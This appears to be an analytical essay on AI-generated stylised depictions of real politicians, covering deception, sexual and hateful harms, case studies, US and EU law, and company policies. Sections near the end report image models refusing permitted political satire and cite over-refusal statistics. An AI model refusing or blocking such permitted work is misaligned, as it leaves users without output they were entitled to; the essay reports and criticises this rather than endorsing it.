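| Hateful stereotyping | The picture repeats a degrading idea about a group | No |
| Unauthorised commercial use | A seller profits from the person's fame | No |

Deception is the harm most closely tied to realism, because people treat a fake recording as evidence only if they think it is real. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 cases and found that 58 misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, most often through imitation video or audio. The study collected only disinformation, so it can't show how often cartoons cause other kinds of harm.

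If a sexual picture of a real person looks like a photograph, viewers may believe that the person posed for it. Whoever made it has also used the person's identity for sexual purposes without permission. A cartoon is much less likely to mislead viewers, but it still involves this use of the person's identity. Bariach and colleagues cite theorists who consider such images an invasion of privacy even though they don't show the person's real body. On this view, the harm begins when someone makes the image, whereas damage to a reputation begins when someone shares it. A social network can limit the spread of a defamatory cartoon, but only the company running the generator can stop it from producing a sexual one.

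An unrealistic picture can also humiliate someone, though realism can make the humiliation worse if people think the embarrassing event happened. Humiliation is the hardest of these harms to write a rule against, because political caricature is supposed to make powerful people look ridiculous. A filter that blocked every humiliating picture of a head of government would block most good cartoons of one.

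People can also use an unreal style to excuse threats. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025), a study of AI images on 4chan's politics board, describes a picture of Sheriff Mike Chitwood looking frightened, with the hero of the video game Minecraft behind him. A man had threatened Chitwood and added the words "in Minecraft", as if that made the threat fictional. The picture implies that the police should therefore leave the man alone. It may not itself be a threat, but it makes light of one against a real person and uses the game's style to help excuse it.

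The same study describes an imitation Disney-Pixar film poster that mocks Jewish families with an antisemitic stereotype. It shows no identifiable person, so a filter for public figures would not catch it. In September 2025 Trump posted a video that put a sombrero and an exaggerated moustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives. Jeffries called it racist. The video used a stereotype of Mexicans, so it also demeaned many people who did not appear in it, whether or not viewers believed Jeffries had worn the hat. Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz then posted a video of Senate Democrats in sombreros.

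Commercial use of a likeness depends on whether customers recognise the person. A realistic picture can also give the false impression that a film star endorsed the product. Bariach and colleagues trace disputes over drawn likenesses to 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed.

### JD Vance and James Talarico

On 1 October 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted an AI video of Vice President JD Vance presenting a programme called "A History of Couches". The fake Vance admires the posture, elegance and control of the Chesterfield sofa, according to TheWrap's *Gavin Newsom Joins Trump AI Meme War*. The Daily Beast took the video as a dig at a false rumour that Vance once had sex with a piece of furniture. Another video Newsom posted that day gave Vance a squeaky voice and cartoonish clothes. It is unclear which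 tool made the videos.

Hardly anyone could have mistaken these videos for real recordings of Vice President Vance. They ridiculed him, and the couch joke had a sexual edge, but it contained no sexual scene and made sense mainly to people who already knew the rumour. Soave (2025), writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, saw nothing wrong with Newsom using his own speech to belittle Vance. CJR objected that Newsom seemed to contradict the spirit of a law he had signed the year before, which required platforms to remove deceptive altered content during elections. The objection would be stronger if the videos had been deceptive. A rule against humiliation that blocked them would protect one of the most powerful people in the country from a political rival's ridicule.

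An AI-generated ad attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, is harder to judge. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative non-profit, published it in June 2026. It shows Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about giving children hormones and changing their gender. *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes the figure as lifelike. The ad is therefore photorealistic, but it is also clearly a parody, since few people would believe that a Senate candidate had filmed this. AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* calls it a deepfake. The word is often used this way, but it is misleading here if a deepfake has to pass as an authentic record.

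The song still misrepresented Talarico's position. The lyrics have him count "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favourite things, but he had said in an interview on 8 June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Viewers could know that he had never sung in a dress and still be misled about his policy. If Citizens for Sanity had used toy bricks and kept the lyrics, the ad could have misled them just as easily. A safeguard that checked only for photorealism would block the original ad and allow the toy-brick version.

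Another of the group's ads showed Talarico rolling out a welcome mat at the border. He had said the border should have a welcome mat "and a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock. Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads mocking him within days. By 22 June, the ads had received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, and most of the ads were still on X. Impressions count each appearance on a screen, so the number of people who saw the ads was probably smaller.

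Talarico's campaign accused his opponents of distorting his likeness to mislead voters. In *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache*, Egan and Stein (2026) explain that a candidate can either answer such an ad and draw attention to it, or stay silent and risk voters believing it. Bariach and colleagues count the pressure to issue a denial as a separate harm. A cartoon can create the same pressure if it contains a claim that voters might believe.

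*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of political uses of AI, distinguishes deepfakes from "deep roasts", which are satirical depictions that mock candidates. The Talarico ad fits the description of a deep roast, but it also spread a false claim, so a video that viewers recognise as mockery can still mislead them.

Realism matters more when the scene is ordinary. During a Republican primary in Kentucky, an ad used AI to show Representative Thomas Massie dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. These are everyday activities, so a viewer who missed the joke had less reason to doubt the footage. A cartoon version would mislead fewer people but keep the sexual insinuation about all three. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that Massie's side also used AI, in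 ads that included an elephant with Trump-like hair. The elephant could not deceive anyone, and its hair served only to show whom it represented.

### A cartoon of a woman under arrest

On 27 March 2025 the White House posted an AI-generated cartoon of a woman crying while an immigration officer handcuffed her. It imitated the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025) compares the cartoon to the Ghibli-style portraits people were making with ChatGPT that week, but does not establish which tool the White House used.

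The woman was not a public figure. According to NDTV, she was probably a convicted fentanyl trafficker who had been deported from the United States and was arrested in Philadelphia for allegedly trying to return. Common Dreams describes the cartoon as an altered image of her arrest. If so, it may not have misled viewers about what happened. It still harmed her by turning her distress into a joke for a large audience, and the gentle style made the joke crueller. Her conviction makes the arrest newsworthy, but the government could have reported it without the cartoon.

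Safeguards for public figures would probably not have helped her. A blocklist of famous names would not include hers, and a rule against deception might allow the image. OpenAI's later consent rule for edited pictures would cover such a case only if someone started from a photograph.

Ten months later the White House posted a realistic picture of another woman in tears. She was Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal officers had arrested over a protest at a church in Minnesota. The homeland security secretary had already posted the original photograph, and the White House's version was altered to show her crying. Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day. White House officials responded to criticism by saying "the memes will continue".

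Each picture humiliated the woman it showed, but the realistic one of Levy Armstrong also gave false evidence of how she had behaved. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the information scientist David Rand, who said the realistic picture's purpose seemed "much more ambiguous" than that of the administration's earlier cartoons. Rand thought that calling it a meme was an attempt to pass it off as a joke like those cartoons. A ban on realistic alterations would have prevented the deception about Levy Armstrong, but it would not have protected the woman in the cartoon.

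### Toy-brick videos about the Iran war

The pro-Iran videos of spring 2026 came mainly from Explosive Media, a group based in Tehran. Until March it made Farsi videos with human presenters, which attracted little attention. On 7 March it switched to English and to toy-brick figures of Trump, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others. 404 Media (2026) could not establish which tools the group used.

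RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a report by a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign information operations, estimates that at least 83 million users saw the videos that month. It also gives 83 million as the total number of views, so the number of different people is uncertain. The unit considers the group, Explosive Media, likely to have links with Saeed Jalili, a senior Iranian security official. The group presents itself as independent, but its representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", according to The Jerusalem Post. Viewers may have been deceived about who was behind the videos, even though nobody mistook the plastic Trump for real footage.

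One AI video from Iran showed Trump drowning in a river of blood. That could be a threat, but wartime propaganda often shows enemy leaders meeting a bad end, and the picture alone contains no call to attack him. The image of Netanyahu drinking blood is a clearer case of hateful stereotyping, because it recalls the centuries-old lie that Jews kill people for their blood. In a BBC interview reported by MyJoyOnline, the group's representative said that the videos were "anti-Zionist", not antisemitic, and that the image stood for atrocities Netanyahu had committed. A cartoonist can accuse a prime minister of atrocities without using that image. Drawing it in toy bricks doesn't weaken the stereotype and may bring it to a younger audience. RRM Canada thinks many Canadians under 16 probably came across the videos.

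YouTube removed Explosive Media's channel in April. The group said YouTube had cited "violent content", and asked on X whether its Lego-style animations were really violent, The National (2026) reported. YouTube later told The National that it had acted under its policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams, but did not specify the breach. The removal is therefore poor evidence of how YouTube treats toy likenesses of politicians. New accounts kept appearing as platforms shut old ones down.

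### Whether people change their minds about the person shown

A picture may change what viewers think of the person in it even if they know it is fake. No published experiment appears to have tested this with AI-made cartoons of a named politician. The nearest evidence comes from studies of realistic fakes shown with warnings and from older research on political humour.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 participants in total. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video in which an invented local official admitted to taking a bribe. In the third, an invented vegan influencer admitted to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version with background noise covering the incriminating words. The table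 shows how many participants judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Control video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the warning removed only about half of the video's effect (39 of 76 percentage points). Among participants who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% still relied on the video to judge the person guilty, so any disbelief in the warning does not explain the result.

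These figures probably overstate what would happen with a real politician. Participants knew almost nothing else about the invented official, so they may have treated his confession as part of the story they were asked to judge, an ambiguity Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. Voters who watch a fake video of Vance, by contrast, already have opinions about him. The study's videos were also realistic and serious, and Clark and Lewandowsky doubt whether people respond to satirical deepfakes the same way.

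*Beyond Credibility* (2025) showed 802 participants different kinds of misleading video with the same politician and the same false message. Participants rated the deepfake low in credibility, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician. In an experiment with 2,085 participants, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos suggesting a scandal damaged an innocent politician whether the technique was crude or advanced, while text-only fakes did not. The use of video therefore seems to matter more than technical polish, but even a crude fake looks much more like a recording than a toy-brick film does.

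A label identifying AI as the author may weaken an argument even less than it weakens fake evidence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written political messages and found that such labels changed beliefs about who wrote them without making them less persuasive. This is reasonable, since a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A caption on a cartoon may also fail to make it less persuasive, though the study did not test images.

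Research on political humour gives less cause for concern. In *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians*, Mendiburo-Seguel, Vargas and Rubio (2017) showed Chilean students a comedy routine that insulted several politicians by name. Average trust in politicians fell from 30.2 to 23.6 on a 100-point scale and had recovered to 29.1 a week later. A serious political video produced almost the same fall and recovery, so the humour itself may have added little.

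Another group then received political cartoons twice a day for a week, and their trust did not fall. This is weak evidence against the idea that repeated ridicule reduces trust, because only 54 people in the cartoon group completed the study, none of the cartoons showed an identifiable politician, and a week is short compared with an election campaign.

Humour about a particular person may have more effect on opinions of that person. Mendiburo-Seguel and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw the comedian Tina Fey impersonate Sarah Palin were more likely to disapprove of Palin's selection as a vice-presidential candidate. Those viewers presumably knew they were watching a comedian. The closest study to political cartoons of real candidates is Baumgartner's *No laughing matter?* (2013), which surveyed young adults about animated clips attacking candidates in the 2008 presidential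 campaign. People who watched the clips rated public officials, the government and the news media lower than people who did not. If participants chose whether to watch, the more cynical ones may have been more likely to watch.

Changing people's opinion of a politician isn't necessarily a harm. Critics want to lower it, and a fair cartoon may do so by drawing attention to something true. The deepfake experiments are more worrying because the accusations in them were false.

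### The argument for leaving unreal pictures alone

Someone who thinks that a visibly unreal picture of a politician needs no safeguard could argue as follows:

1. Safeguards on pictures of politicians are there to prevent false beliefs.
2. People do not form false beliefs from a picture they can see is unreal.
3. Politicians should put up with any other harm that such a picture does.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The third premise draws on a centuries-old tradition of cartoonists mocking rulers, and the media scholar Henry Jenkins told Retro Report that memes are "the people's editorial cartoons". Image generators let people who can't draw make such cartoons. They also make it easier for governments to produce them as propaganda, which a company can't easily block without blocking ordinary satire. 404 Media compares an Iranian cartoon of demons inside Trump's brain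 with a Second World War poster of snakes and skeletons inside Hitler's. A filter that checked only the pictures would have little basis for treating them differently.

However, the tradition of ridiculing what politicians do and say gives little support to a sexual cartoon of a politician, which can degrade its subject without making any point about their conduct. A racist caricature also hurts people who never sought office, and a threat can put its target in danger however unrealistic the drawing. The third premise is therefore too broad. The first also misdescribes existing rules, since OpenAI forbids harassment and hateful content regardless of style.

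The tradition is an even weaker defense when powerful people mock less powerful ones. In October 2025 Trump posted an AI video showing him dumping brown sludge on protesters, and House Speaker Mike Johnson defended it as satire. One researcher told PolitiFact that Trump can always say such videos were "simply a joke, parody, or satire". A safeguard can't rely on that description, because anyone can give it. The woman in the Ghibli-style cartoon held no office, so an argument about what politicians should tolerate doesn't apply to her.

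A cartoon can mislead viewers about a person even when they know the events it shows didn't happen. For example, viewers could be misled about Talarico's policies without believing that he sang in a dress. But his opponents could have made the same claim about his policies in a speech or a leaflet, and journalists and the candidate can check his views on surgery for minors better than an image filter can. The case for blocking easily checked falsehoods, such as the wrong polling date, is stronger, whatever the visual style.

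## Satire, parody and caricature as exemptions

Many laws and company rules that restrict fake pictures of real people make an exception for satire, parody or caricature. These categories don't depend on drawing style, as the examples in the US Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) show. Thomas Nast's cartoons after the American Civil War were satire because they attacked William "Boss" Tweed and his associates for corruption in New York. Hustler's 1983 parody copied the layout of Campari advertisements in which celebrities discussed their "first time". Cartoonists caricatured Franklin D. Roosevelt by drawing him with a jutting jaw and a cigarette holder. One picture can be all three, but a caricature can also contain no satire, such as a souvenir drawing that exaggerates a president's ears for an admirer.

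Hustler's parody paired a photograph of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, with an invented interview. The court called it a caricature, using the word for more than exaggerated drawings. It quoted a dictionary definition that covers "imitating" a person as well as picturing one.

A realistic video can also be satire. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a maker of political videos, posted an imitation campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice mocked her own qualifications. A cartoon can be abuse if it criticises nothing its subject has done, as when someone draws a senator in a sexual scene and sends her the drawing every morning. The toy-brick arrest could be satire if it makes a point about the politician's corruption, or harassment if someone posts it under every photograph of the politician's children.

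### American law

Hustler published a fake interview in which Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother and suggested that he preached only when drunk. In small print at the bottom, the magazine told readers not to take it seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably believe that the ad described real events, but it awarded him $100,000 plus punitive damages for emotional distress.

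The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for the distress such a publication causes unless it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Falwell had argued that the ad was too outrageous to deserve the protection that political cartoonists enjoy. The court agreed that the ad was inferior to Nast's work, but doubted that any principled standard could separate the two. An outrageousness test would let jurors punish a joke because they disliked the views it expressed.

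The Falwell ruling therefore gives more protection to an insult that nobody believes than to a false claim that people might believe. In the ad that showed James Talarico in a dress, the lyrics about his policy on surgery carry more legal risk than the dress. The ruling also restricts only courts and governments, so OpenAI can still refuse to make a picture that no American court could punish anyone for.

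The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A computer-made image counts as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". If the victim is an adult, the offence also requires that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm, and it carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

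A sexual cartoon of a senator is not a digital forgery, however degrading it is. A photorealistic version can be one even if its maker calls it satire, because the Act has no satire exemption. The condition about public concern might still protect some political uses. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. That provision does not repeat the word "indistinguishable", so its effect on sexual cartoons is less certain.

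The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Under this bill, a replica has to be "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular person. A toy-brick politician may be readily identifiable without being highly realistic, but a toy-brick film with a convincing copy of the politician's voice could still contain a replica.

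Satire that looks or sounds real would need one of the bill's exclusions, which cover "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody if the use is consistent with the public interest. The exclusions do not apply to replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct. The bill does not define "bona fide" or satire, so a court might have to decide whether a video like Kohls's was sincere satire or campaign propaganda labeled as a joke.

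Satirists may need this exclusion because Falwell's case might not protect them. The court mentioned an earlier ruling that the actual-malice rule does not apply to claims over a person's right of publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of one's identity. The bill's property right is closer to the right of publicity than to a claim for hurt feelings.

The bill as introduced in May 2026 excluded replicas "produced or used" for satire, but the version the committee reported in June excludes only those "used" for it. This fits the rest of the bill, which makes people liable mainly for publishing replicas. A company that offers a general-purpose image generator would not be liable for what its users publish, though it would be liable if it designed or marketed a product specifically to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. The bill would therefore give OpenAI little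 legal reason to refuse users' requests for satire.

Websites that host the pictures would have more reason to be cautious, because they would have to remove a replica after a valid complaint to keep their protection from lawsuits. Some might remove satire too, to be safe. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, lists among the changes a new counter-notice procedure meant to protect free speech.

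The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June, McDermott reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

California had already tried to regulate election deepfakes, partly in response to Kohls's video. One law, AB 2839, allowed lawsuits over deceptive digital media about candidates in the months before an election. Another, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such media. AB 2839 covered only media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, which excluded obvious cartoons. It allowed realistic satire and parody only with a disclaimer at least as large as any other text in the video. Kohls objected that this disclaimer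 would have filled his screen.

In Kohls v. Bonta, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled in August 2025 that it violated the First Amendment. The judge also struck down AB 2655 that month, because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. So only the AB 2839 ruling is evidence of how far a state can restrict political satire. CJR accused Gavin Newsom of contradicting the spirit of a law with his JD Vance videos. That law appears to be AB 2655, which the judge had struck down more than a month before Newsom posted the videos.

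### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition excludes the toy-brick arrest, but it would cover a fake courtroom sketch that passed for a record of a real hearing. Such a sketch would probably not be "highly realistic" enough for the NO FAKES bill.

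Under the Act, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial. If the deep fake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the user must still disclose that it contains AI-made material, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A comedy programme could presumably put the notice in its credits instead of over the image. AB 2839, by contrast, required a disclaimer that would distract from the joke.

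The word "evidently" could exclude deadpan satire from the lighter duty. A realistic video of a minister calmly announcing an absurd policy may be funny because viewers need a minute to notice the absurdity. That delay might keep the video from counting as evidently satirical, even though its maker intended it as satire.

Companies that provide generators have a separate duty to mark synthetic images in a form that software can detect, and the Act does not limit this duty to deep fakes. A toy-brick image of a politician can therefore need a machine-readable mark even though nobody has to put a visible notice on it.

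European copyright law's definition of parody comes from a case about a cartoon of a real politician. In 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a member of the far-right Flemish party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars whose cover imitated that of a well-known comic book. The original cover showed a character scattering coins to a crowd. Deckmyn's version replaced the character with the mayor of Ghent, and some of the people collecting the coins with people of colour and people in veils. The comic's rights holders sued.

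In a 2014 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. It doesn't need to be original in any other way or make fun of the work it imitates. A toy-brick arrest scene that borrows the look of the Lego films to mock a politician could therefore be a parody of the films.

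The court added that national judges must strike a fair balance between the rights holders' interests and the parodist's freedom of expression. If a parody carries a discriminatory message, the rights holders have a legitimate interest in not having their work associated with it. A work can therefore meet the definition of parody and still lose some of its protection. But the test protects the owners of the comic book and does not settle whether the mayor could complain about the picture.

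In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a draft amendment to the Copyright Act that would give people a right against the publication of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of people in power, but not misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or important interests. This wording would allow a realistic joke about a minister, but might not allow one that gave the wrong polling date. A final law could change the wording.

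The table shows which texts have definitions that exclude cartoons and which protect cartoons because of their purpose. Here, "cartoon" means only a cartoon that nobody would mistake for an authentic record.

| Text | What it covers | Cartoon of a politician | Realistic satire of a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hustler v. Falwell, 1988 | Public figures' claims for emotional distress | Protected unless it makes a false factual claim with actual malice | Same rule |
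| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Intimate forgeries "indistinguishable" from authentic images | Outside the crime by definition | No satire exemption if the image is intimate |
| NO FAKES bill, 2026 | "Highly realistic" replicas | Picture outside by definition; a copied voice may not be | Exempt by purpose, unless sexually explicit |
| California's AB 2839, struck down in 2025 | Election media that falsely appear authentic | Outside by definition | Exempt by purpose, with a large disclaimer |
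| EU AI Act, 2024 | Deep fakes that falsely appear authentic or truthful | Outside by definition | Covered, with a lighter disclosure duty |
| Deckmyn, 2014 | Copyright in the imitated work | May be exempt by purpose if it is a parody | Same test |
| Danish draft, 2025 | Realistic imitations of a person | Outside by definition | Exempt by purpose, unless it is dangerous misinformation |

Most of the recent legislation does not cover cartoons, whether satirical or merely degrading, because legislators wrote it mainly to deal with fakes that people could believe. The exemptions for satire, parody and caricature therefore matter mostly for realistic pictures and voices.

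### Satire in company rules

In 2025, OpenAI began to allow pictures of public figures, partly to allow satirical and political speech. At the same time, it began to allow hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, so a cartoonist could put a swastika on a politician's armband to condemn the politician's views. Both decisions treat purpose as a reason to permit a picture that might otherwise look suspicious.

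OpenAI's treatment of religious satire is harder to interpret. A footnote in its September 2026 system card describes the subjects grouped under "Other", including religious satire, as "long-tail categories that should be protected against". OpenAI does not explain whether this means all ridicule of religion or only pictures that attack believers. The footnote is weak evidence of a general ban because it is about test categories.

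Still, the broad reading would forbid a good deal of valuable satire. Hustler's parody mocked a famous preacher as a hypocrite, so it was religious satire as well as political. OpenAI could reasonably refuse the sexual part of that joke. But a cartoon of a preacher counting money during a sermon may make a serious point about fraud, and it should not be forbidden just because its target is a preacher.

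Google's policy on prohibited uses allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Satire isn't on the list. A satirical cartoon could qualify as art, but Google decides whether it does.

The Washington Post reported in March 2023 that Midjourney blocked images of Xi Jinping, China's leader, while allowing images of many other politicians. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, had defended the block by arguing that letting people in China use the technology mattered more than letting other users make satire. The argument has some force, since a Chinese ban could have cut many people off from the tool. But the block let a government intolerant of ridicule decide what people in other countries could make with it. Midjourney's rules may have changed since the report.

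### Context that a generator cannot see

An image generator has to accept or refuse a request before anyone publishes the picture. A satirical magazine could print a toy-brick scene of a politician's arrest beside an article about the politician's corruption trial, or a stranger could send the same picture to the politician with a threat. Both users could type the same request and call it satire.

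A picture's purpose is hard to judge, even for researchers who see it after publication. In *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe how they built a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University. Coders looked at each picture and its accompanying post and comments, then assigned one or more goals, such as satire, reputational harm or entertainment. The paper acknowledges that this involves subjectivity and inference. An output check must judge the picture without the post or comments, because neither exists yet.

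The coders could also assign several goals to one item. This is sensible because satirists often want both to damage a politician's reputation and to entertain people. A filter that had to label such an item either "satire" or "attack" would leave out a label that also applies.

One reply is that a picture can include some of its own context. Hustler's ad had a disclaimer, and the magazine's table of contents listed it as fiction. An absurd scene or a caption can also be a cue that a picture isn't meant as fact. A generator can also add a visible label to a realistic picture that it might otherwise refuse to make. Viewers who see the label have less reason to mistake the picture for a recording, whatever the user intended.

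A parody label can be lost when a video is shared. Kohls identified his Harris video as a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X with a caption that did not mention this. Many viewers probably recognised the joke from the script alone, but someone who heard only ten seconds of the copied voice had much less to go on. A drawing style is harder to lose, because cropping an image of a toy-brick politician does not remove the toy-brick look.

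Visible cues that a picture isn't real are a good reason to exempt it from a rule against deception, but not from a rule against harassment or sexual content, because harms such as threats and sexual degradation don't depend on realism. The NO FAKES bill similarly withdraws its satire exclusion from sexually explicit replicas. A generator that follows this approach can generally allow ridicule without first establishing that it is satire, while refusing the few kinds of content that a satirical purpose would not excuse.

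### How common satire is

A safeguard that blocks satire does more damage if satire is a large share of what people make. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, reported that most incidents in the Purdue database were meant as satire. The next most common goal was to harm someone's reputation, followed by entertainment. Daniel Schiff, one of the database's founders, described the fakes that criticised candidates or misled people about them as extensions of familiar political stories, such as Harris being a communist or Trump being a fascist.

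The later paper *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of 70 items about the 2024 US presidential election, separating realism from hostility. It uses "deepfake" for any such media, including pictures that could not fool anyone.

| | Favourable to the person shown | Hostile to the person shown |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
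| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

More than three-quarters of the sample was unrealistic, but not all of that was satire. The largest group flattered its subjects by making them superheroes or angels. The unrealistic and hostile group comes closest to satire. Wack and colleagues note that creators often describe such pictures as satire, and warn that the pictures may influence opinion through humour and association without deceiving anyone.

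Other collections also contain much that was not meant to deceive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found no deceptive intent in half of the 78 cases of AI use it examined from 2024 elections. That half included parody and satire but also chatbots' wrong answers to sincere questions, so the satirical share is unknown. In *Generative Propaganda*, people working against disinformation in Taiwan and India had expected mainly deceptive fakes but saw relatively few. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that Indian campaigns had used the technology only to reach voters and make political memes.

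These figures don't measure what people request from image generators. Walker and colleagues found incidents through English-language news sites and social media, and followed links from one to the next, so their database over-represents pictures that attracted attention. It also includes fakes made with ordinary editing software. Counting incidents gives a forgotten joke the same weight as a fake that millions believed. Still, the figures show that a rule written only for deceptive fakes would not fit much of the political material people share.

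### Refused satire

On 5 December 2026, Bryxí (2026) described in *AI-Dictatorship* how all five AI models he asked refused to make a picture of Elon Musk with a damaged prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that some researchers associate with antisocial personality disorder. His target was what he considers Musk's disregard for human life, and he did not claim that Musk had the disorder. He contrasted the refusals with the brutal satire of the French magazine Charlie Hebdo.

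The request is arguably satire, since it uses a grotesque image to criticise a powerful man's conduct. Magazine readers would probably take the damaged brain as a metaphor. But there was some reason for caution, because without the surrounding article, a realistic brain scan with Musk's name on it could look like a leaked medical record, and even a cartoon could suggest that people with brain injuries are immoral. Offering an obvious cartoon of the same idea might have been a good response, but according to Bryxí, the models would not engage with the premise at all.

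This is one idea from one writer, who does not name the five models or the style he requested. He calls the refusals part of a pattern and cites a Gizmodo test in which Grok, Gemini and Meta AI wrote a political chant while ChatGPT and Claude refused. That test involved text, and the companies' chatbots responded differently. ChatGPT's refusal to draw a cartoon of Trump in spring 2025 is a closer case because it involved an image. These cases show that refusals of satire happen, but not how often.

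OpenAI's over-refusal figures are the closest thing to systematic evidence. In 2025, the company tested its image rules with thousands of artificial conversations. The filters alone refused 10.1% of the requests that the rules allowed. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 17.0%, while the rate of forbidden output fell only from 3.1% to 2.5%. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these rates may not hold for ordinary use.

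OpenAI's over-refusal rate on prompts modelled on real use was 0.7%, but OpenAI did not report satire separately. A low overall rate can hide a high rate for a rare kind of request. If one in every 200 permitted requests were for political satire, a system that refused all of them and no other permitted requests would have an over-refusal rate of 0.5%, lower than OpenAI's.

The September 2026 card does not report an over-refusal rate. Its main measure of failure is the share of forbidden images that reached the user, so a generator that refused all satire could get a perfect score.

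## Writing a rule for stylised depictions and testing it

A workable rule would allow an image of a president as a toy figure at a desk but block a sexualised cartoon of an actor. Both images show a recognisable person in a stylised form, so a ban on photorealistic depictions would allow both, and a ban on recognisable likenesses would block both. A company could distinguish them by asking several narrower questions about each request. The questions and outcomes below are illustrative, not an industry standard.

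### Six questions for each request

1. Is a real person recognisable?
2. Could the picture pass as a record of a real event?
3. What does the picture show the person doing or saying?
4. Is the person a minor?
5. Has the person opted out of being depicted?
6. Does the picture visibly criticise the person's public conduct?

The second question leaves out whether the event happened because fake pictures of a real event can still mislead people. US forces did capture Nicolás Maduro, but fake pictures of the capture misled people about what it looked like.

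Splitting a rule into questions may also make it easier for software to apply, although the evidence is mixed. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested AI models that judge whether pictures break rules on sexual and violent content. When the largest model received all the rules at once, it judged 85.5% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.8% when the researchers gave it one rule at a time and divided each rule into conditions. For a rule against fatal injuries, for example, the model had to decide whether a person or animal was visible, whether the body had bloody injuries, and whether the injuries looked fatal.

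However, the new method also corrected for the models' tendency to favour certain answers whatever the picture showed. Without that correction, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 66.6%, about the same as when it received all the rules at once. Splitting the rules may therefore do little by itself to make an automatic judge more accurate. It still lets a company see which answer caused a refusal and change one policy, such as the one on opt-outs, without rewriting the rest.

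Precise wording seems to help too. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a rule about people in swimwear. One banned "suggestive" poses, and the other banned poses with the legs more than 90 degrees apart. The model judged 74% of the test pictures correctly under the vague rule and 98% under the precise one. The researchers generated separate test pictures for each version, so the precise rule's pictures may also have been easier to judge. The precise rule also describes the harm less well, since it would ban a picture of a synchronised swimmer doing the splits.

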